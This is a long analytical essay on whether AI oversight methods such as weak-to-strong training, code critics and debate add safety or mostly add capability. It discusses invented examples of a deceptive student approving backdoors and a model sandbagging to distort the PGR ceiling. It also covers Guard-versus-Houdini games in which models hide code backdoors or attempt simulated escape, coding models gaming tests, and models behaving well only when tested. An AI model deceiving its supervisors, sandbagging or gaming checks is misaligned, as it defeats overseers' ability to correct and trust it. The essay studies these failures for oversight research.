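Critics can reply that this is ordinary capability training with cheaper labels, and the methods' supporters sometimes describe them in similar terms. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post, introduces the idea as "an approach to alignment (and capabilities)". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups the label-fitting method with debate as ways for models to improve accuracy without external supervision.

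Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. The ceiling in the PGR formula is the accuracy the same model reaches with correct labels. If a developer already has those labels, a method with a PGR of 1 saves money but produces no better model. On tasks where nobody has correct labels, the method may make the model better than the developer could otherwise have made it. People also can't supervise these tasks well, so the capability gain is likely to be largest on the tasks that most need oversight.

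There is little evidence that these methods make models better at coding, because none of these studies measured whether a trained model wrote correct programs more often, or whether a better judge of programs improved a model that writes them.

Over-optimisation is a further risk if a developer uses the student as a reward model. Jan Leike, who worked on both OpenAI's 2023 study and Anthropic's 2026 one, acknowledges in his blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that he had not yet studied how well such reward models withstand it. Some later evidence comes from the Claude assistant, which learned from an unsupervised reward model and still matched its counterpart on average. Leike also concedes that using weak-to-strong training on tasks nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization".

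Anthropic hopes to see similar generalization in automated research. It had Claude research weak-to-strong training partly because PGR gives a clear score, and suggests that better methods could later help train models to judge research that is harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that training on easily supervised tasks will reliably carry over to hard ones. One remedy it lists is to get better at evaluating the hard tasks, so that researchers can check whether the training worked, but weak-to-strong training was supposed to avoid the need for that evaluation.

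PGR also says little about a model that deceives its supervisor. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models won't be deceptive before further training, and Canavan and colleagues leave out models that deliberately interfere with the methods. Suppose a student reviews 1,000 code changes, ten of which contain a backdoor. It correctly approves the 990 safe changes but also approves all ten backdoors, so its accuracy is 99%. If the supervisor's accuracy is 80% and the ceiling is 99.5%, the student's PGR is 0.97. (The numbers are invented.)

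A test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe changes would expose this student, and Anthropic's coding data was balanced this way. But such a test can only include known backdoors. Researchers can also measure deception directly, as Anthropic did in a later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

A model that withholds its ability could distort the ceiling as well. Suppose it could reach 95% on a task but never scores above 75%, even when developers train it on correct labels. The measured ceiling would then be 75%, and a student that scored 75% after training on a weaker supervisor's labels would have a perfect PGR of 1.

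## Testing whether an oversight method is separable from capability

Performance gap recovered rises whenever the student becomes more accurate, so it can't be used to distinguish better supervision from greater ability. Researchers have tried two ways to tell them apart. One is to score many existing models on safety and general ability and see whether the same models lead on both. The other is to change only the oversight while holding the models, or at least their ability, constant.

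### Ranking models by ability and by safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large comparison of safety and capability scores across models. The title means presenting capability gains as safety progress. They took three steps to find out which safety benchmarks make this easy.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as exam questions and grade-school mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
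2. They combined each model's 12 scores into a weighted sum. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that spreads the models out as much as possible. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by this ability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

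They call the result the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two and the order of the bottom two, the correlation is 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long stories | 88.8% |
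| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The study includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers often use them in oversight experiments. Scores on both rose with the models' general capability, and almost as closely with training compute. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so making them more capable would not, by itself, have fixed it.

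Ren and colleagues note that pairs of ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and treat anything under 40% as low. But a benchmark tends to correlate more strongly with a combination of 12 benchmarks than with a single one. The ability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, which implies that a typical one had a correlation of about 84% with it (the square root of 0.708). GPQA's correlation is a little below that and QuALITY's a little above, so both behave much like ordinary ability benchmarks.

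Ren and colleagues concluded from this that benchmarks for scalable oversight are very easy to use for safetywashing. They also wrote that many of the methods tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

### A set of questions is not a method

The correlations support the conclusion about benchmarks much better than the conclusion about methods. Each model answered the GPQA and QuALITY questions with nobody supervising it. The results show that more capable models know more science and understand stories better, but they don't show how much a critic or a debate helps someone judge a fixed model's answers.

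Oversight experiments even need questions like these, because in a sandwiching experiment the model has to know things that the people supervising it don't, and more capable models usually do. When Bowman and colleagues ran one on QuALITY, people who could talk to the model did much better than either the people or the model alone. The correlations were computed from scores like the model's own, so they don't measure the benefit of the oversight method, which is how much the people improved.

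Researchers can therefore answer the criticism by holding the model fixed when they compare oversight methods. Ren and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that such norms tend to erode. Early research on whether models cope with corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards measures that correlated more strongly with it. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it in the easiest way, which is often to build a more capable model. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs still commonly hold the model constant.

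Their preferred remedy is a measure that controls for ability by design, and they illustrate it with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is a common measure of it. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another says it is 95% sure and is right 85% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second gets the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.24, because it is more accurate. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1%.

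With code, too, the number of correct programs at the end of an experiment depends on both the coder's ability and the quality of the checking. The share of faulty programs that a reviewer catches depends much less on how often the coder is right.

### What later studies found

Later studies support a general ability score but find that safety scores are less consistent with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks meant to measure the same one. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *Safetywashing*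 had similarly found a capabilities correlation of 76.8% for the BBQ questions whose text makes the right answer clear.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, says that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, so results seem to depend on which benchmarks researchers choose. A low correlation with ability also doesn't mean that a benchmark measures safety in general. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* to compare benchmarks that had shown little connection to ability. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others agreed very little with one another.

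*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, comes closer to oversight because one of its benchmarks, R-Judge, tests models as checkers. The model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each record is safe. The study compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with their scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and on GPQA, which it used as a measure of ability.

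| R-Judge measure | Rank correlation with MMLU | Rank correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, weighting safe and unsafe records equally | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of safe records judged safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

More capable models were better checkers overall, but they were hardly better at avoiding false alarms on harmless records. A researcher could therefore report a strong link between capability and checking performance, or almost none, depending on the measure. Another problem is that a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on R-Judge's official metric, F1, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

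The correlations also depend on which models are tested. On the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records judged safe was 0.85, not 0.16. They also saw an apparent trade-off between that share and resistance to harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Even a stable correlation wouldn't show that capability causes safety. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they may also have had more safety training. If developers changed how they trained models for safety, the correlation could change even if the benchmark stayed the same.

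### Holding the judge or the coder fixed

A more direct test gives the same judge the same questions with and without the oversight method. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* that the judge's accuracy can still mislead. Current models usually tell the truth, so a weak judge who believed a strong model without checking its answers would often be right. Comparing this judge with one who gets no help makes the problem worse, because deferring to the model will look like a large improvement.

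One proposed test measures how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In an invented example, a judge using one method gives the true answer a 90% chance after the model argues for it, but gives the false answer 85% after the model argues for that instead. Under a second method, the two figures are 80% and 30%. The judge does better under the first method if the model is truthful, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts would lose very little reward by lying under the first method and a lot under the second.

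Researchers can test code reviewers on a fixed set of programs from a frozen coder. If a new reviewer finds more faults in the same programs, the coder's ability can't explain the improvement. Researchers have to count both faults found and false alarms, because the revised programs' pass rate also rises when the reviewer supplies the solution. Training the CTRL critic with reinforcement learning improved the revised programs considerably but barely improved the critic's verdicts.

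Freezing the coder also doesn't stop the reviewer from getting better at coding. *Critique-Coder* found that adding some training on judging programs made a model better at writing them. A full test would therefore measure how often the reviewer's own programs pass, before and after training. OpenAI hasn't published that measurement for Codex, which uses one model to both write and review code.

### When both sides become more able

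A fixed-model test shows what a method adds today, but the overseer and the system it supervises will both improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how this might affect oversight by having models of different ability play four games. In each game, an overseer called the Guard tries to stop an opponent called the Houdini from getting past it.

Every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

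1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then plotted both ratings against each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once the player has nothing left to improve. The slope of the rising part is how many points of skill a player gains per point of general ability.

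| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated escape | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The last column is for a final Houdini 400 general points above the first Guard, with intermediate steps allowed. In each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random also wins it half the time.

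In Backdoor Code, the Houdini must alter a competition program so that it still passes its hidden tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard reads the altered program and tries to notice. Guards started with an advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' skill rose faster with general ability than the Guards' did.

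Suppose that a Guard gains 0.2 points of skill for each point of general ability and a Houdini gains 0.6 (both slopes are invented). If they start level and both gain 200 points of general ability, the Guard's skill rises by 40 points and the Houdini's by 120. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 39%, even though it is a better reviewer than before. An improvement that makes both the reviewer and the coder more able can therefore leave people less safe.

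The Houdinis' improvement is harder to interpret because most of it was in programming ability. More capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. A less capable coder would have failed before anyone reviewed its work.

These results suggest another way to define separability: a separable oversight method should raise the Guard's skill at every level of general ability, whereas ordinary capability research only moves the Guard further along the existing line. Engels and colleagues didn't train any Guards, so they measured the existing line but didn't test whether a method can raise it. Their setup was also easier than real oversight in some ways, because they told the Houdinis to misbehave and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena is also a rough measure of general ability, with a capabilities correlation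 of only 62.1% in *Safetywashing*.

### Abler models make more of the same mistakes

A reviewer's accuracy is a poor guide to which of a particular coder's mistakes it will catch. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each get 90 out of 100 problems right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about one problem. But if they were both wrong on five, a reviewer that judged programs by its own answers would miss half of the coder's mistakes.

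Error consistency measures this difference by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Here, the models would agree on 82 problems by chance (both right on 81 and both wrong on one), but they agree on 90. Their error consistency is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. It would be zero if their mistakes were independent and one if they were identical.

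Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing each one only with models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by itself.

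The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small model scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks, depending on the judge.

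In weak-to-strong training, students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own, but the correlation between similarity and gain shrank from −0.85 to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. A supervisor sometimes knew things that the student didn't learn even from correct labels, so the "strong ceiling" used to calculate performance gap recovered is not a true limit on what a student can reach.

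Goel and colleagues found only correlations. To prove that similarity causes the damage, they would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. They also didn't test coding tasks. Their results still give researchers a reason to test a reviewer on the mistakes of the coder it will supervise, and to repeat the test when either one changes. Both could improve on every benchmark while the faults that neither detects become a larger share of those that remain.

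### Reporting ability alongside safety

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows one way to report safety and ability together. The researchers had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Public benchmarks can already measure these problems, so the researchers contrast them with scalable oversight.

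For each problem, Claude tried to improve the model on three to five safety benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a result from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also kept one safety benchmark hidden from Claude and tested the best methods in simulated conversations and on larger models. A method that used a trick to greatly improve one benchmark would have been unlikely to pass all these checks.

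The researchers separately tested each trained model's general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and ability to follow instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's.

The leading method beat the original model on the hidden safety benchmark for all ten problems. The technical appendix reports declines in some capability scores, although Anthropic's announcement says that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases and mathematics scores in seven, but the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

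The check missed these losses because the tests were short. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, a confidence interval extends more than six points in each direction, so two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of almost 13 points. Any one of these losses could be chance. But if the training had no effect on following instructions, all ten scores falling would be about as likely as ten coin tosses all landing tails, or one in a thousand. That figure is rough because some of the cases used the same original model. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

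The loss may also explain some of the safety gain. Two of the five largest falls came with the fixes for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it reads. A model that had become worse at following any instruction might seem safer in both cases.

The check is also limited for the dispute over coding because it can reject a method that makes a model much less able (a large alignment tax), but not one that makes it more able (a capability externality). None of the three ability tests involves programming, either. A version suited to overseeing code would need to include the pass rate and report both gains and losses.

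### Comparing two coders of equal ability

When an oversight method also changes the coding model, researchers can compare that model with one that reached the same coding ability without the method. They could use this comparison to test ratings from people who had a critic's help.

1. They measure the original coder's pass rate, and how many of its faulty programs get past a group of reviewers.
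2. They train one copy of the coder on the ratings made with the critic's help.
3. They train another copy without the critic, save versions of it along the way, and choose the version whose pass rate matches that of the first copy.
4. The same reviewers check programs from all three coders without knowing which coder wrote them.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers and hidden tests that catch every fault:

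| Per 100 tasks | Pass rate | Faulty programs | Faults the reviewers miss | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coder | 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Trained without the method | 68% | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Trained with the method | 68% | 32 | 12 | 62.5% |

With the method, missed faults fall from 20 to 12. With an equally capable coder trained without it, they fall to 16, because that coder also writes fewer faulty programs. Half of the improvement therefore comes from general ability, and the other half comes from reviewers catching a larger share of the faults. Reporting only the fall from 20 to 12 would make the method look twice as good for safety as it is.

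The even split depends partly on which change is calculated first. If the method had raised the share caught to 62.5% and left the pass rate at 60%, reviewers would have missed 15 faults, five fewer than before. The higher pass rate would then have accounted for the other three. Researchers can avoid arguing about the split by publishing the whole table.

They would also need many more tasks, because a difference between 12 and 16 missed faults in 100 tasks could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in rates that size at the usual significance level, they would need nearly 1,200 tasks for each coder.

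The misleading-code experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues came close to this comparison, but with a harmful result. Training barely changed how often the model's programs were correct, yet raters approved many more of the faulty ones. If the result survives the criticisms of that experiment, it shows that oversight quality can change a great deal while coding ability stays the same. None of the coding studies covered so far compares an oversight method with training to an equal pass rate and finds that reviewers miss fewer faults with the oversight method.

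Researchers who can't train a matched coder can adjust for ability statistically. Wang and colleagues did this with their agent benchmarks. They ranked models on two safety tests, one for resistance to harmful tasks and one for resistance to jailbreaks, then removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge predicted. What was left still had a correlation of 0.72, so general knowledge alone didn't explain why the rankings agreed. With only 19 models, though, the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

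Both approaches equalise only the abilities that researchers measure. Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge but not for planning or tool use. Two coders with the same pass rate might differ at finding security holes or at persuading a reviewer that a program works. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can count a missed fault only if somebody eventually finds it, so the comparison is least informative about faults that nobody involved can find.

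The test also can't predict what other people will do with a method. A reviewer that catches more faults at equal ability can still supply the training score for a stronger coder. *Confirmation bias* (2025), citing earlier work, makes the general point that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. In the invented example, the researchers stopped training at a pass rate of 68% to make a fair comparison. A company with the same critic could keep training, measure only the pass rate, and not check how many faults its reviewers miss.

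## Whether safety researchers should do this work

A researcher who builds a better critic for code can't control how companies use it, so people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether safety researchers should do this work. They have argued mostly in blog posts and forum threads, and rely more on rough guesses than on measurements.

### Asking only for work that people can judge

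The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that nobody should try to build an AI that runs a company, an example people often use to motivate scalable oversight. It says researchers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, unaided or with conventional tools, and should seek broad agreement not to attempt anything more ambitious. With that goal, there is little need to supervise work beyond human understanding, so research on how to do it looks mostly like capabilities research. In programming, this would mean asking models for changes that a programmer can read rather than a million lines of complicated code.

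One commenter on the post replied that the danger comes from an AI's ability to run a company, whether or not anyone gives it that job. If developers keep training larger models but fine-tune them only on tasks whose outcomes provide a score, the models will get better at manipulating the score. Coding models already do this in a small way, as the Qwen Team found when they rewarded a model only for passing tests. Without better oversight, developers can still train coding models, but they have to rely on the tests.

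Another reply is that pursuing the modest goal would also make models more capable. People can't supply enough labels to make a model dependable even at simple tasks, so researchers would have to make models learn from fewer examples.

### Trusting the assistant

A later addition to the post says that circularity is a bigger problem than capability gains. If people trust a system because an AI assistant helped them check it, they also need a reason to trust the assistant. The post compares this to a proof by induction without a base case, because nobody has yet built an assistant known to be safe.

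The objection is strongest when one model both writes and reviews the code, as in OpenAI's Codex. Even then, it applies more to faults the reviewer leaves out than to faults it reports. A programmer can check a reported fault, such as a crash on an empty list, by running the function. But if the reviewer reports nothing, the programmer has to trust it or search for faults alone.

The post suggests one use of scalable oversight that avoids most of the problem. People would judge a system twice, with and without AI help, and deploy it only if they found it safe both times. In an invented example, unaided reviewers catch 50% of dangerous code changes and reviewers with a critic catch 70%. If their misses are independent, 15% of dangerous changes get past both. If the unaided reviewers miss everything that the assisted ones miss, 30% get past. As long as the unaided reviewers work as carefully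 as before, a misleading critic can't reduce the share caught below 50%. But the second review takes human time, which scalable oversight is supposed to save, and adds false alarms.

### Whether companies would do it anyway

A commenter on the same post expects companies to solve superhuman supervision without help. As models improve, companies will have strong incentives to train them beyond human level, and will look for ways to do it as soon as the problem becomes tractable. The commenter therefore thinks safety researchers should work on problems that companies neglect, but makes an exception for supervision on specific questions of human values, such as wellbeing.

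In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika also say that safety researchers should avoid side effects on general ability, and warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. Commenting as Dan H on a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, Hendrycks objected that it gave a company credit for having someone work on scalable oversight without requiring the company to use the methods on its main models. He wrote that the scorecard rewarded the wrong thing, because companies can easily describe work towards superintelligence as scalable oversight.

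Some companies have built checkers for reasons other than safety. DeepSeek trained its proof verifier to help solve research-level mathematics, and GitHub sells code review to programmers.

Supporters of oversight research draw the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. They argue that if companies will develop these methods anyway, a safety researcher who develops them first adds little to the danger. *Quick thoughts* advises extreme caution with this argument. The argument can fail at a tipping point, where one person's refusal to do the research has a large effect on what others consider acceptable, and nobody knows in advance where that point is for a given kind of research.

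If the work would have happened anyway, so would both its harms and its benefits, and the researcher has achieved nothing by doing it. To justify the work, supporters need to show that it matters when the work is done or who does it.

Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that others would certainly have developed the method eventually, but that doing it before it mattered commercially let researchers start earlier on harder problems, including debate and recursive reward modelling, which build on RLHF. In the discussion below the post, he concedes that this head start was worth less than he had hoped, because debate and task decomposition needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to show interesting results. Researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for larger models.

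Who does the work may also matter, because companies and safety researchers measure different things. A company that wants better code has little reason to test which of two equally able coders makes faults that reviewers miss. If companies will build good critics anyway, safety researchers have more reason to run these tests than to build another critic.

### Estimating the harm from faster progress

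Christiano also argues that safety research speeds up AI very little, because few people do it, they aren't trying to accelerate progress, and extra researchers bring diminishing returns. His "wild guess" is that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thinks a safety community that avoided everything useful would lack the engineering experience to make its later methods work. He compares avoiding such work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will go on resenting taxes.

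He thinks delay has another drawback. If people avoid methods that bring out what models can do, they will underestimate the models for longer and then catch up suddenly. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so a slow start followed by a sudden rush would gain little.

A critic in the comments thought RLHF had done far more harm. The critic credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano replied that the free chat interface and the stronger underlying model mattered more, and that a similar product trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

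Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they estimated the size of ChatGPT's effect. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5%. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the whole product, so they don't show how much of the effect came from RLHF.

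Even if people agreed on the size of the effect, they would still need to weigh it against the benefit. One proposal is to value a project at *S* − *XA*, where *S* is the safety progress it brings, *A* is how much it accelerates AI, and *X* is how much safety progress would make up for one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project has an *S* of 1 and an *A* of 0, while another has an *S* of 10 and an *A* of 1. The second is better if *X* is below 9. Choosing the project with the highest ratio of safety progress to acceleration would mean choosing the first, however small its benefit.

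People who prefer a strict rule against capability gains can accept this arithmetic but doubt that researchers will apply it well. Nobody knows *A* in advance, and researchers have a motive to underestimate it if they want to do a project or their employer wants the result. A rule to keep measured capability gains as small as possible is cruder, but researchers would find it harder to interpret in their own favor.

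Christiano rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and asks researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. He favours, among other things, training models to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge them and no other feedback on the final result is available. Training critics by rewarding them when a revised program passes its tests doesn't fit this description well, because the tests already provide that feedback. Work on the faults that tests miss fits it much better.

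### Why low costs matter

Supporters also argue that companies are more likely to use a safety method if its drawbacks are small. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, describes three kinds of drawback, which he calls alignment taxes, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

| Tax | What the developer gives up | Leike's example |
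|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability on some task | The first InstructGPT got worse at some question-answering and translation tests |
| Development | Researchers' time, computing and payments to raters | InstructGPT cost perhaps 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Delay before release | Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three |

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the safer model needs to match the other one. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much computation, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post says 40%, which counts the original attempts as extra.)

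A method can lower one of these taxes while raising another. Process supervision, for example, improved accuracy but required paid labels.

Leike thinks a company could lose many customers over even a 10% performance tax, because they can easily switch to a competitor. His example of a negative tax is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth of the size.

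Hendrycks and Mazeika agree with Leike that cheaper safety features are more likely to end up in products. But Leike thinks that making the model more capable helps a safety method spread, while Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it a side effect to avoid.

A company that adopts a method may not use it in the safest way. OpenAI set up its code reviewer to suit busy programmers, but a safety team looking for backdoors might prefer more warnings. Competition can therefore affect how a company sets up a method as well as whether it uses one.

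Leike also expects the performance tax to matter less when companies use AI to do alignment research, since that work doesn't have to compete for customers. If the research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a company might still be willing to pay. An oversight method for this purpose could be expensive and slow, and wouldn't need to improve code.

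### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further than Leike. The post, from a company whose work includes alignment research, AE Studio, argues that safety methods that improve a model are better than methods that merely avoid making it worse. It expects companies to keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so it concludes that the best method would remove the danger and improve models so much that every competitor has to adopt it.

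AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found. These answers don't establish that such work is acceptable, and people who do it have an interest in thinking that it is.

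The post's main example is RLHF, which every major AI company adopted because it made models more useful as well as less toxic. The post acknowledges that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much stronger models. It also cites process supervision, with OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way.

Commenters also questioned what the tax should be measured against. Thinking through the consequences of an action before taking it may help an agent succeed. Considering whether the action is ethical as well takes slightly more time than considering only success. The method has a negative tax compared with an agent that doesn't think ahead, but a positive one compared with an agent that thinks ahead only about success.

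The prover-verifier game likewise made the model more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than training for correctness alone did. A company that cared only about accuracy would therefore train for correctness alone.

The most serious reply is that making AI more useful through safety research doesn't make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs ten years to build a very powerful system that is safe and six years to build one that isn't. A method that helps with both might reduce these to eight years and four. The safety research has become commercially useful, but a careless company still finishes four years before a careful one, and the world has two years less to prepare. To help, a method would have to shorten the safe route more than the dangerous one, or make the dangerous route unattractive.

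AE Studio accepted this distinction. It replied that it welcomes capability gains from safety research only when they come from methods whose safety benefit can't be removed without losing the gain. Companies would then adopt these methods instead of ones that improve models without making them safer. According to the post, robust methods of this kind don't yet exist. Code critics don't clearly qualify, because a developer can train one to raise the pass rate and ignore the faults that tests miss.

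*Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), a later essay aimed partly at policymakers, compares safety methods to the design of the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers' emphasis on low weight and manoeuvrability as naive, but these qualities became an advantage. The analogy works best for safety properties that customers can notice, as pilots could notice that a light aircraft turned well. A programmer can't tell whether a program contains a backdoor too well hidden for anyone to find.

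### Methods that companies keep private

Leike writes that alignment shouldn't be a competition and that researchers should share their progress freely. Sharing is easiest when a method has no commercial value. A company whose new critic model makes its coding model better would lose its advantage over competitors by publishing the details. Its safety researchers may also prefer secrecy, because publishing would help everyone build more capable models. If the company keeps the method secret for either reason, other companies don't get the safety benefit.

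A large coding gain therefore gives the company that discovered a method more reason to use it, but also more reason to keep it secret. Leike's argument that cheap methods get adopted depends on other companies knowing about them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing whether the method makes models safer or only makes them appear safer to the company's own reviewers.

So far, companies have published some of this work and withheld other parts. The Qwen Team described its monitor for shortcuts in detail, including how the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI described how its code reviewer works but hasn't said whether training a model to review code also made it better at writing code. That result would matter to competitors, and it would help outsiders judge how much this safety work also advances capabilities.

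A participant in a forum discussion suggested having a trusted intermediary decide which details companies can safely share, but wasn't sure the safety-relevant parts could be separated from the rest. A benchmark such as GitHub's ReviewBench comes closer to being separable, because it lets others measure reviewers without revealing how to train a good one. It still affects capabilities somewhat, since developers can use the scores to guide training.

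### Speeding up only the abilities that help safety

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers proposed deliberately accelerating certain abilities so that AI becomes good enough to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. These abilities include philosophy and other conceptual reasoning, where there is no answer key. The researchers think current models' weakness in these areas holds back safety research in particular.

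Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back ordinary AI research, which also involves vague problems and results that are hard to check. They doubt that anyone can improve philosophical reasoning without improving other kinds. Asking models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers and later inspired the training behind reasoning models. Critique-Coder offers a small example from code. The model that practised judging programs also got better at logic puzzles.

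Critics also see a tension in how supporters defend the idea. Supporters tend to say that improving these abilities is tractable because companies have neglected them. But when someone raises the side effects, supporters say that companies have already found all the easy improvements to general ability. Both claims can be true only if the two kinds of ability barely overlap.

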